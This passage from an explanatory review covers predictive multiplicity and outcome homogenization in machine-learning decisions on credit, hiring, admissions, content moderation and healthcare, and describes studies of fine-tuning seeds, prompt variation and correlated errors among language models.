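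Ganesh and colleagues separate answers that are consistently right, consistently wrong, and too dependent on the prompt to count as either. They use a self-consistency of 0.8 as the threshold for consistency. Models with accuracies of 25–30% on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT were consistently right on only 15–20% of questions, so part of their measured accuracy was luck. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, while those on Med-HALT were much more often random, perhaps because the models were guessing.

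The difference between consistency and correctness matters for tools that try to detect false answers from signs of uncertainty. Ganesh and colleagues tested four such tools on three question sets. The tools' average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six. Those six results make the researchers' conclusion that the tools detect consistency and not correctness too strong, but a bank still could not rely on such a tool to find an error that the model makes every time.

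Giving the model documents to consult made more answers consistently right, but it also turned some consistent errors into random ones. Paraphrases of the same question sometimes retrieved different documents, so wording could also affect the answer through the search.

These percentages come from fairly old models and may not hold for current ones. Ganesh and colleagues also did not check that every paraphrase kept the meaning of the original question. A figure such as 60.5% describes only the prompts tested, not every prompt a bank might have written.

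### Fine-tuning the same model again

Even with a fixed prompt, a bank that fine-tunes a model could have ended up with a different model. *Fine-tuning multiplicity* is predictive multiplicity among models fine-tuned from the same original. To test for it, Hamman and colleagues converted rows of data into sentences that state each column's name and value, then fine-tuned the language model T0 on 64, 128 or 512 examples from each of six datasets. They repeated each fine-tuning run 40 times with different seeds.

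At least two of the resulting models disagreed on between 6% and 29% of cases, depending on the dataset and the number of examples. On German credit data, the models were right about 71–72% of the time and disagreed on 17–23% of applicants. Using more examples did not reliably reduce disagreement. On the credit data, disagreement was highest with 512 examples, but on a dataset about cars it fell from 19% with 64 examples to 8% with 512.

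Training 40 models is expensive, so Hamman and colleagues propose estimating stability from a single model. Before a language model processes a text, it converts the text into lists of numbers called an *embedding*. Their method works as follows:

1. Record the probability f(x) that the model gives its chosen answer for person x.
2. Make k slightly altered copies of the person's embedding, x₁ to xₖ, by adding small random changes.
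3. Record the probability that the model gives the same answer for each copy.
4. Take the average of these probabilities and subtract their average distance from f(x).

The result is the person's *local stability*:

S(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σᵢ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

If the model gives an applicant and all her altered copies a probability of 0.9, her score is 0.9. If half the copies get 0.9 and half get 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the average distance is 0.2, so her score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The idea came from experiments on artificial data, where fine-tuned models had irregular patches of contrary predictions even where they should have been confident. The patches moved when the seed changed, so a person close to one might get a different answer from a model fine-tuned with another seed.

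Hamman and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average probability across possible fine-tunings is at least S(x) − ε with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−kε²/32), where k is the number of copies. With ε = 0.2 and the 30 copies they used in their experiments, this lower bound is only about 4%, and raising it to 95% would take roughly 2,400 copies. The result also holds only when ε exceeds a quantity that a bank cannot compute. In practice, a bank can therefore justify using the score only by how well it predicts actual conflicts.

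On census income data, the new method had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the rate of disagreement between pairs of models, against 0.62 for the model's own probability. On the German credit data, it did slightly worse than the model's probability, at 0.54 against 0.57. Training 100 models on the census data took 456 minutes and evaluating them took another 95, while the new method needed less than five minutes of training and 19 of evaluation.

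Hamman and colleagues also report that 20% of predictions on a hospital dataset were confident but unstable. They trained only one model on that dataset, so "unstable" means that a prediction had a low score, not that models were observed to disagree. The breakdown is doubtful because it classes another 22% of predictions as stable but not confident, even though a score can never exceed the model's own probability under the published formula.

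### Deciding which cases a person should review

A single model cannot reveal that its rivals confidently disagree with it. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, therefore combine several fine-tuned models into an *ensemble*, which averages their outputs. For M models and S altered copies v₁ to v_S of a person's embedding, their score is:

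c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − (1/SM) Σⱼ Σₖ |fₖ(x) − fₖ(vⱼ)|

Here fₖ(x) is model k's probability of a "yes", and f̄(x) is the average across models. The first term is the *ensemble margin*, the distance between that average and the 0.5 threshold. The second is how much the models' outputs change, on average, when the embedding changes slightly. Cases with low scores go to a human reviewer.

Suppose three models give an applicant a probability of 0.9 and two give her 0.1. The average is 0.58, which is 0.08 above the 0.5 threshold. If small changes to her embedding move the outputs by 0.05 on average, subtracting that from the margin leaves a score of 0.03, and a person would probably review her case. A bank that used only one of the first three models would have seen a confident approval.

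Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on two language tasks and two tabular ones. For each combination of task and model, they built a pool of 100 fine-tuned models with error rates within three percentage points of the best, then drew smaller ensembles from it. In one task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, a single model's score failed to flag about 40% of that model's errors. The share fell to about 25% with three models and about 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement came with the first ten models.

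Catching more errors required people to review more cases. The rule for setting the review threshold let the share of cases sent to a person exceed the ensemble's error rate by up to 15 percentage points. In the sentence task, where the error rate was about 17%, people could have to review almost a third of all cases. If all the models make the same confident mistake, the score is high, so nobody reviews the case.

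Banerjee and colleagues also found that their score tracked disagreement better than an earlier score from Hamman and colleagues. They criticize the earlier score for rating some people as unstable even when every model confidently answers "no". That criticism would apply if the score used the probability of "yes" for everyone, but Hamman and colleagues used the probability of whichever answer the model chose. The comparison therefore probably overstates the new score's advantage.

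Both methods need access to the embeddings, which a bank renting a model through an online service may not have. The bank can still vary the prompt and count how often the decision changes.

### Content moderation

Social media platforms use models to decide which posts to remove or label. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an older type of language model 40 times to recognize toxic text, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions with error rates close to that of a published model. For 34% of texts, at least two of these versions disagreed about whether the text was toxic. The figure was 24% in a second family of 16 versions.

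Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases, but most of the conflicts were less evenly split than a coin flip. Two randomly chosen versions from the first family disagreed on 8.3% of all texts. Among the texts with any conflict, this corresponds to a typical split of about 30 versions to five. The texts were also unusually hard, because researchers had designed several of the datasets to challenge such models. In three of the four datasets, the published model classified only 58–68% of texts correctly. In the fourth, where its accuracy was 83%, the versions still conflicted on 29% of texts.

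The versions conflicted more often on texts that human annotators had disagreed about, but they also conflicted on some that every annotator had labelled the same way, so the difficulty of the texts does not explain all of the disagreement. In the first family, the versions conflicted on about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of those attacking women or men.

Later work varies the prompt instead of the random seed. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) tested four language models on hate speech classification, using prompts that assigned them one of 16 personality types. The assigned personality changed the classifications, although it had no bearing on whether a text was hateful.

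Current models look steadier in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on posts from the platform Bluesky with four versions of its policy, from brief definitions to the full rationale and detailed rules. At a temperature of zero, the decision whether to flag a randomly chosen post stayed the same across all four versions for 95% of posts with the model gemma4 and 96% with qwen3.5. But a model that never flagged anything would have been 100% consistent, and human annotators judged only 2.7% of these posts harmful, a smaller share than the 4% to 5% on which each model's decision changed.

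Majumdar and colleagues tested gemma4 with two prompts on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. One prompt contained the full policy, and the other gave example posts instead of the detailed rules. Gemma4 gave 82.4% of the posts the same label under both prompts. Some of the differences were only between kinds of sexual content, but gemma4 labelled 27 posts safe under the policy and harmful under the examples. Annotators agreed with the safe label for 22 of those posts.

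Not all of these changes are arbitrary, because the prompts contained different information and a more detailed rule should change some decisions. To measure prompt multiplicity, a platform would have to reword the same rules without changing their meaning and count how many posts get a different label.

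## How an arbitrary score becomes a person's outcome

Two models can give the same person different scores that still lead to the same outcome. Banks, universities and hospitals turn scores into decisions through further steps, and each step can reduce, preserve or amplify the difference between the scores.

When a decision depends on a threshold, two scores lead to different outcomes if they fall on opposite sides of it and to the same outcome otherwise, no matter how far apart they are.

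### When a person makes the final decision

Many organizations show the score to a trained reviewer, who then decides. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an arbitrary choice of model, by changing the score, also changes the reviewer's decision. The randomized experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle.

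The university had made standardized tests optional and wanted another signal to help admissions officers divide their attention. The researchers built two models that predicted whether the university would admit an applicant. They used the same features and method for both, but trained Model 1 on one year of past decisions and Model 2 on two. The models scored 86.9 and 87.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks admitted applicants above rejected ones. The officers saw each prediction as a score from 1 to 10.

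The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, with an average gap of 1.5 points across the whole pool. For each application, the officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model and did not know which model it was. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is consistent with no effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an effect of one point would raise a typical applicant's chance by about a quarter.

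If officers followed the score, a wider gap between the two scores should have made more difference. The admission rates show no steady trend:

| Gap between scores | Model 1 scored higher: officers saw higher / lower score | Model 2 scored higher: officers saw higher / lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4.4% / 5.2% | 4.8% / 5.1% |
| 2 points | 5.3% / 4.3% | 4.5% / 3.1% |
| 3 points | 5.3% / 1.6% | 2.7% / 1.6% |
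| 4 points | 1.8% / 4.6% | 5.7% / 2.0% |
| 5 points | 0.9% / 4.8% | 0.0% / 4.7% |

The paper's breakdown has the wrong sign for applicants whom Model 1 scored higher, which makes the two columns look more contradictory than they are. At gaps of two and three points, applicants in both columns did better when officers saw the higher score. At five points they did worse, though only 462 applicants had a gap that wide. A real influence should not reverse as the gap widens, so the pattern may be noise, but it is not strong evidence that the score had no influence.

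Most applicants with conflicting scores had little chance of admission anyway, which could hide an effect, so Lee and colleagues looked separately at the 3,561 whom at least one model had scored 9 or 10. About 9% of them got in, and the average difference was still only about half a percentage point. The study measured admissions, not officers' ratings, so a higher score may have improved an officer's opinion of some applicants without changing the decision.

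The experiment cannot show why the scores mattered so little. Officers may have ignored them, or they may have used them while discounting small differences. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but this would be true even if no officer had looked at the scores, because the models were built to predict admission. If officers did ignore the scores, the models' arbitrariness did not affect admissions, but the university also got no use out of the models.

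The result may not hold where reviewers have less experience or freedom, or where the score is presented as a recommendation. The two models were also trained on data from different years, so some of their disagreement may reflect real changes in admissions rather than chance.

Other field studies that Lee and colleagues review had mixed results. Judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, narrowed a racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. Judges in Kentucky overrode the recommended bail conditions with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. None of these studies compared equally accurate models, but they give little reason to assume that a human reviewer will always reduce the effect of a model's faults.

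### When there are only so many places

A hospital with 250 places in a programme usually takes the 250 patients with the highest scores. A patient can therefore get a place under one model and lose it under another that gives her the same score, because the second model raises another patient's score above hers.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, argue that in such cases the important question is which sets of people the decider could have chosen. *Allocation multiplicity* exists when several selections would be equally useful, meaning that they contain the same number of qualified people. If n people include n′ who are qualified, and a model fills k places with k′ qualified people, the number of equally useful selections is:

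C(n′, k′) × C(n − n′, k − k′)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Suppose ten people compete for five places, six are qualified, and the model picks four of those six and one unqualified person. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose the four and C(4, 1) = 4 ways to choose the one, so 15 × 4 = 60 selections would have been equally useful.

Researchers have hoped that a large Rashomon set would let deciders find less discriminatory models, or give a person rejected by one decider a chance with another. Jain and colleagues point out that these benefits depend on the models selecting different people. They tested this on partly synthetic hospital records, counting patients as qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses the following year. In one set of simulations, about 320 of 1,000 patients qualified for 250 places. The researchers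 produced near-best models in four ways:

| What varied between models | Good models | Different selections | Qualified patients whom no model selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,674 | 502 | 10% |
| Training sample | 997 | 997 | 16% |
| Order of training data | 959 | 75 | 29% |
| Small changes to a network's weights | 999 | 54 | 27% |

Any one of these models left out just under a third of the qualified patients. When the features varied, some other model selected about two thirds of those patients, but when the data was shuffled, other models selected hardly any of them. Even the two-thirds figure probably overstates a patient's chances in real life, because a patient can't apply to 1,674 hospitals.

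The search for a less discriminatory model also had limited success. Among equally sick patients, the good models consistently gave Black patients lower scores than white patients, although race was not a feature. Even in the models' most equal selections, the Black patients chosen had 12% to 19% more chronic illnesses than the white patients chosen. An equally useful selection existed in which the Black patients had 14% fewer.

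However, nobody could have made that selection in advance, because it depends on knowing who will be ill next year. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from information missing from the records, and searching for other models would not fix that part. Jain and colleagues see this as a reason to collect better information, and also suggest filling some places by lottery.

### What the rejected person learns

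American lenders must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) reports that lenders may list no more than four reasons and that neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason. When a lender uses a credit-scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

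These rules tie the explanation to the model that the lender used. A notice can comply with them without telling the applicant that an equally accurate model would have accepted her. The explanation then reflects an arbitrary choice of model, and it may make the rejection look better founded than it was.

Even if every good model rejects the applicant, the reasons in her notice can depend on which model the lender used, because the models may rely on different features. Apicella and colleagues call this *decision-basis multiplicity*. They look for it by comparing estimates of how much each feature contributed to a decision, but caution that different estimates do not prove the models work differently internally.

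### Advice that stops working

A lender may also advise the applicant to make changes, such as paying off a credit card. Researchers call such advice *algorithmic recourse*. Following it can take months, and by then the lender may have replaced the model.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how much harder it is to give advice that works under every good model. He trained 24 linear models on German credit data and limited how far an applicant's record could change. Within that limit, 92.5% of the rejected applicants he tested could win approval from a single model, on average, but only 57.2% could win approval from all 24 with the same change. When he raised the limit from 2 to 5 units, his method found such a change for 99.7%. The units measure statistical distance between records, not the money or time a person would need to make the change.

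Advice that satisfies every known model can still fail under a new one. On another credit dataset, Jabbari's method found changes for every applicant tested that satisfied all 24 linear models. He then drew 50 more models from an approximation of the Rashomon set, and none of the changes satisfied all 50.

Advice that is safer, meaning more likely to still work after a model update, can place a greater burden on some groups. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) shows that safer advice directs people towards records like those of many past successful applicants, who often come from the majority. Across 36 datasets, safer advice generally also came with larger differences between groups in the effort needed to follow it, when each group's effort was weighted by how often the model rejected that group.

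They propose that the lender share the work. If a piece of advice succeeds under a share p of good models, and the lender trains k of them at random, the chance that at least one honours the advice is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is one half, training three models raises the chance from 50% to 87.5%. That figure is for one applicant, but the lender has to use the same model for everybody, and a model under which her advice works may be one under which someone else's fails. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models preserved more of the advice overall, though not always all of it. The gain was small where very little of the advice had worked before.

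### Grounds for complaint

An applicant who learns all this might appeal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that a strange explanation is weak grounds for an appeal, because it shows that there is an error somewhere but not that the decision was wrong. The paper instead considers disagreement among rival models drawn at random from the developer's own selection process. This evidence would bear directly on the applicant's complaint, but she could rarely get it without the lender's data and cooperation.

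Arbitrariness alone is usually not enough for a legal complaint. In the United States, a *disparate impact* claim challenges a policy that harms a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, more than others. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) reported a general consensus that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allowed such claims against lenders, though the Supreme Court had not ruled on the point. Multiplicity can help such a claim, because an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups undermines the lender's argument that it needed the model it used.

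But the eight creditworthy applicants in the earlier example, whom one model approved and the other rejected, would have no such claim, because both models treated the two groups identically. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar gap in Canadian hiring law. It argues that if decisions about a protected group are more arbitrary than decisions about others, this could count as discrimination. People outside such a group, or in one that the system treats no worse, lack a comparable argument. They may still lose out in practice, because applicants who don't know what employers' models reward can't tell which applications deserve the most effort.

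### What lay people consider fair

*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 358 American adults about whether multiplicity makes a system unfair. Each person considered a system for one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours or choosing whose taxes to audit. Participants rated the system's fairness, learned that a second model agreed with experts as often as the first but sometimes disagreed with the first, and then rated the system again.

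The average rating did not change significantly. Participants became slightly less confident that the system would make good and fair decisions, but slightly more willing to see it used. The design may have hidden a larger effect, because the survey explained multiplicity and said it was common before anyone gave the first rating. The survey also never told participants that the choice of model had changed their own result, which might have bothered them more.

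Respondents had much clearer views about what should happen when two models disagree. When choosing between pairs of options, they picked a human expert in about 80% of the pairs that included one, and a random choice in only 28% of the pairs that included it. The preference for an expert was stronger when the stakes were high. They also disliked keeping the first model's answer, which is the usual practice, but preferred it to a random choice. These two options are much alike for someone facing a single decision, since she can't predict the result of either. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may value a fixed model because it seems more accountable, but the survey included no question about their reasons.

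## Why systems built on the same data or model fail the same people

A rejected applicant can try another lender, but this helps only if the second lender does not repeat the first one's mistake. *Outcome homogenization* is the extent to which the same people get the bad outcome from every decision-maker. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave the first mathematical definition of it. For k decision-makers:

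Outcome homogenization = P(all k fail the person) / (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₖ)

Here F₁ is the share of people whom the first decision-maker fails, F₂ the share whom the second fails, and so on. The numerator is the observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails. The denominator is the *baseline of independence*, the share expected if the decision-makers' failures were unrelated. A failure can be a wrong prediction or any rejection, depending on what the analyst is studying.

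Suppose three employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of applicants are rejected by all three. If they all use the same model with the same threshold, they reject the same 40%, which is 0.4 / 0.064 = 6.25 times the rate for independent decisions. A ratio of 1 means the rate is the same as for independent decisions, and a ratio of 0 means no applicant is rejected by all three.

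The highest possible ratio depends on how often each employer rejects people. If each rejected only 10% of applicants, sharing a model would give a ratio of 0.1 / 0.001 = 100. A ratio of 5 would then mean that every employer rejects the same 0.5% of applicants, whereas with 40% rejection rates it would mean 32%. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the observed rate.

Researchers often can't link one person's results across organizations, so Bommasani and colleagues also define a version for groups. It uses each group's failure rates instead of each person's outcomes, so it can miss much of the overlap in who gets rejected. For example, two employers might consider the same four applicants, two from each of two groups. If both employers reject the same one person from each group, half of the applicants are rejected by both, compared with the 25% expected if the rejections were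 independent, so the individual ratio is 2. But each employer rejects half of each group, so the group ratio is 1.

### Sharing training data

Bommasani and colleagues hypothesized that deployed systems will more often all fail the same people if they share components, such as training data or a foundation model. They called this the *component-sharing hypothesis*. To test the effect of shared data, they used three datasets in which each person has several outcomes to predict.

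| Dataset | Size | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 contracts | Good or bad credit risk; whether the loan exceeded 2,000 |
| US census survey | 3.6 million people | Employment; income relative to the poverty line; health insurance |
| Law school records | 21,790 students | Passing the bar exam; above-average grades |

They trained one model for each outcome under two conditions. In the *fixed* condition, all the models learned from the same sample of people. In the *disjoint* condition, each learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same population. They tried four kinds of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged their results over 25 runs.

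The fixed condition generally gave more homogeneous outcomes across datasets and model types, though in some settings its outcomes were equally or less homogeneous than the other condition's. Average error rates were nearly identical, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have seen almost no difference. In the census data, the only dataset that included race, homogenization was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1.

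A likely explanation is that every sample is unrepresentative in its own way. If a sample contains few self-employed people, every model trained on it will have few examples of them to learn from. Larger samples have fewer such gaps, which fits the finding that, in the census data, sharing training data made the most difference when samples were small.

The models in each set predicted different things about a person, so the experiments are closer to a case where a bank, an insurer and a welfare office all misjudge someone than to one where three employers all reject them. The experiments may also understate the effect of sharing data, because even the disjoint samples came from one population. Real lenders have different customers, so their records would differ more.

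Models can make similar errors even if their features are not identical. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained eight models on the same Californian house price data, leaving a different variable out of each. The errors of all eight were at least moderately correlated, and the correlations were strong among the models that kept the best predictors, location and income. Similarly, lenders who all rely on credit history could make much the same mistakes even if each adds minor features of its own.

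### Sharing a foundation model

Bommasani and colleagues then tested CLIP, a foundation model for images, and RoBERTa, an early language model. They adapted each model to several tasks, using methods that change the original model by different amounts. *Linear probing* leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a final layer on its output. Fine-tuning adjusts all of its *weights*, the numbers a network learns in training. BitFit adjusts only a few of them. For images, they also trained networks of the same design from scratch.

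The component-sharing hypothesis predicts that homogenization will rise with the share of weights that the models have in common. The results only partly agreed:

| Method | Weights kept from the foundation model | Homogenization, images | Homogenization, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 100% | Middle | Highest |
| BitFit | 99.92% | Not tested | About the same as fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | Lowest | About the same as BitFit |
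| Training from scratch | No foundation model | Highest | Not tested |

The image tasks were to detect whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace. The networks trained from scratch shared no foundation model, yet their failures overlapped the most. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these networks learned the quirks of the one collection of celebrity photographs they were all trained on, whereas CLIP's much broader training made the other networks less prone to this. If so, shared data caused this overlap too.

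Probing homogenized outcomes more than fine-tuning did for both images and text, as the hypothesis predicts. But BitFit left almost all the weights unchanged and still homogenized outcomes about as much as fine-tuning, so the share of weights two models have in common is a poor measure of how alike they are. The text results are also weaker evidence than the image results, because the four text collections, which included film reviews, news articles and hate speech, had no people in common. The researchers could compare only groups of texts that mentioned women, men or neither, so they could not test whether the models would fail the same person.

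These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because CLIP and RoBERTa date from 2021 and 2019, and many organizations now adapt a model just by writing a prompt, which the experiments did not cover. Li and colleagues later fine-tuned a wider range of foundation models, including language models with seven or eight billion parameters. When they changed the foundation model, error rates on different tasks tended to rise and fall together. For example, image classifiers built on one family of models made fewer errors than those built on another, whatever the dataset. Among the text tasks, the pattern held for three that involved sentiment or emotion but was weaker for sorting news articles by topic. A poor foundation model can therefore make many products worse at once. However, the study compared average error rates on different datasets, so it does not show whether those products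 fail the same people.

### Commercial systems that fail together

A person who can choose between several systems needs only one of them to work. *Ecosystem-level analysis* therefore looks at the outcomes each person gets from all the available systems, instead of measuring one system at a time. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method in a study of nine commercial systems from six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three systems recognized emotions in faces, three recognized spoken commands, and three classified texts as positive or negative.

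An audit that ran from 2020 to 2022 provided the systems' outputs on 11 standard datasets. On every dataset, all three systems got the same input wrong more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The share of inputs that all three got wrong ranged from 0.2% to 18.1%. The last two columns below are calculated from the systems' published error rates.

| Dataset | Best system wrong | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
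|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotions (EXPW) | 27.2% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 5 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 |
| Customer reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 |

The ratio is highest for the spoken commands, although far fewer inputs failed on all three systems there than in the emotion data. On many of the datasets, when the best system got an input wrong, both of the others also got it wrong about half the time, and switching to another company's product would not have helped in those cases.

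Toups and colleagues also looked at systems that improved by at least half a percentage point in a year. Inputs that both rival systems got wrong made up 27% of those the improving system could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. Most of the inputs it fixed were ones that at least one rival already got right, so they were probably easier to fix.

Amazon's system, for example, improved on the customer reviews between 2020 and 2021. It corrected its errors on 78 reviews that both rivals had also got wrong, but 78 others became reviews that all three systems got wrong, so the total number of shared failures didn't change. The paper's introduction states that none of the 303 improvements were on reviews that all three had got wrong, which is true only of the net change.

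The systems in that audit are several years old, but newer ones also fail together. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems that handle both text and images on 32 clinical cases. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and there was only one that all of them solved. The cases were chosen to be hard, so these rates are a poor guide to how the systems would do on ordinary patients. The systems also often made the same mistake, which is stronger evidence that they fail together. All seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, and six recommended the same operation for a patient who did not need surgery. A hospital that consulted a second vendor about that patient would probably have received the same bad advice.

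### Hard cases and shared flaws

Systems with nothing in common can still fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose three independently built systems are each wrong 20% of the time. A quarter of the inputs are hard, and each system gets 70% of those wrong and 3.3% of the rest. Even if the systems' errors are unrelated among the hard inputs and among the rest, all three fail on about 8.6% of inputs. That is nearly 11 times the 0.8% expected if their errors were unrelated across all inputs.

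Toups and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the commercial systems. It matched the data only if roughly a quarter of inputs were about three and a half times as hard as average, which they considered extreme. They also used facial images that ten people had each labelled. The systems failed together more often on images the labellers disagreed about, but joint failures exceeded the baseline even where all ten agreed. Ambiguity for humans therefore explains only part of the overlap. The companies disclosed too little about their systems for the researchers to test whether shared components explained the rest.

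People also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' outcomes were even more homogeneous than the models', so replacing algorithms with human experts would not necessarily bring outcomes closer to what independent errors would produce. But on the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' results showed no significant difference by skin tone.

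One remedy is to include difficulty in the baseline, but analysts can't observe difficulty directly. They usually infer it from how many models get a case wrong, so a flaw that all the models share can look like a hard case. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) showed this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. When they compared 40 random forests only with each other and adjusted for difficulty, the forests' errors seemed almost unrelated. When they added other kinds of model, which tended to get different cases wrong, the same forests appeared to agree more than the baseline predicted.

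Analysts who ignore how difficult each case is tend to overstate the effect of shared components, while those who infer difficulty from a set of similar models tend to understate that effect. The 2022 experiments largely avoid this problem by comparing fixed and disjoint conditions. Both conditions used the same tasks and drew people from the same population, so harder cases cannot explain a difference between them.

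### How adaptation restores or removes diversity

When many employers start from one foundation model, how they adapt it affects whether they reject the same people. Suppose the model converts each CV into a list of numbers, and gives the same list to someone who took two years off to care for a parent and someone who was dismissed and could not find work. Employers that use linear probing train a final layer on these numbers alone, so they can weight the numbers differently but cannot tell the two applicants apart. If the numbers leave out information that would have helped the carer, all of these employers may reject her.

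Fine-tuning can change the numbers themselves. An employer whose past carers turned out to be good workers could train the model to recover the distinction, if the CVs contain enough information. Fine-tuning also introduces variation from the random seed, which may by luck give a rejected applicant a chance elsewhere.

Fine-tuning can also make models more alike. If employers fine-tune different foundation models on the same public dataset, the models may all learn its gaps and mislabelled cases. Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models from several developers on the same collection of financial news and found widespread correlations between their errors. The study did not separate the effect of the shared dataset from that of hard cases or the models' similar designs. Separately built language models can also make similar errors without shared fine-tuning, and *Correlated Errors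 in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is greater among more accurate models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that multiplicity makes diverse models possible, but that standard training often fails to produce them unless developers aim for diversity.

The best evidence that local data can produce diversity comes from a hiring platform in Mexico, though it did not involve a foundation model. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, studied three large employers that gave applicants the same 42-question personality test: a consumer goods company, a coffee shop chain and a clothing retailer. For each employer, the researchers trained a random forest to predict from the answers which workers would stay longer than 90 days. They used the same method and features each time, so only the employer's records of who had stayed differed.

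Given one worker who stayed and one who left, each model ranked them correctly at least 85% of the time for its own employer. The researchers then had all three models rank the same 172,242 applications. The rank correlations between the models, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, were between −0.07 and −0.11. On average, the second employer's model put applicants near the middle no matter how high or low the first employer's model ranked them. Pairs of models trained on separate halves of one employer's data had correlations of 0.38 to 0.45, so sampling noise alone does not explain the lack of agreement between employers' models.

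The three employers were hiring for different kinds of work, from warehouses to coffee shops, and may have needed different people. Lenders who all predict default might end up with much more similar models. The researchers also had to build their own versions of the platform's models because they had no access to the originals. Since no worker's record covered more than one employer, they could not check whether someone whom one model ranked low would have stayed longer elsewhere.

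Training each model on the employer's own staff does not guarantee that the models will reject different people either. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found that models from one American vendor rejected the same people more often than they would if their decisions were independent, even though each model learned what a good worker looked like from the client's current employees. The models still scored applicants on many of the same games and took their negative examples from the vendor's database.

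## How similar the errors of different language models are

If two companies' language models make the same mistakes, it helps an employer little to screen CVs with one and check the results with the other, and it helps an applicant rejected by the first little to apply to an employer that uses the second. When language models are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by guessing at random. Researchers disagree about whether this means that the models are too alike or only that the same questions are hard for them.

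### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. For the leaderboards, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Overall agreement would have been a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right.

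| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four. Almost every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than the random rate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models, so a customer could have paid for both without realizing that the second provided almost no independent check on the first.

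Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as the component-sharing hypothesis predicts. On HELM, the difference was small, about 2 percentage points compared with equally accurate models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more there, with agreement about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, a shared company added about 7 points, the same increase in accuracy about 5, and a shared base architecture about 8.

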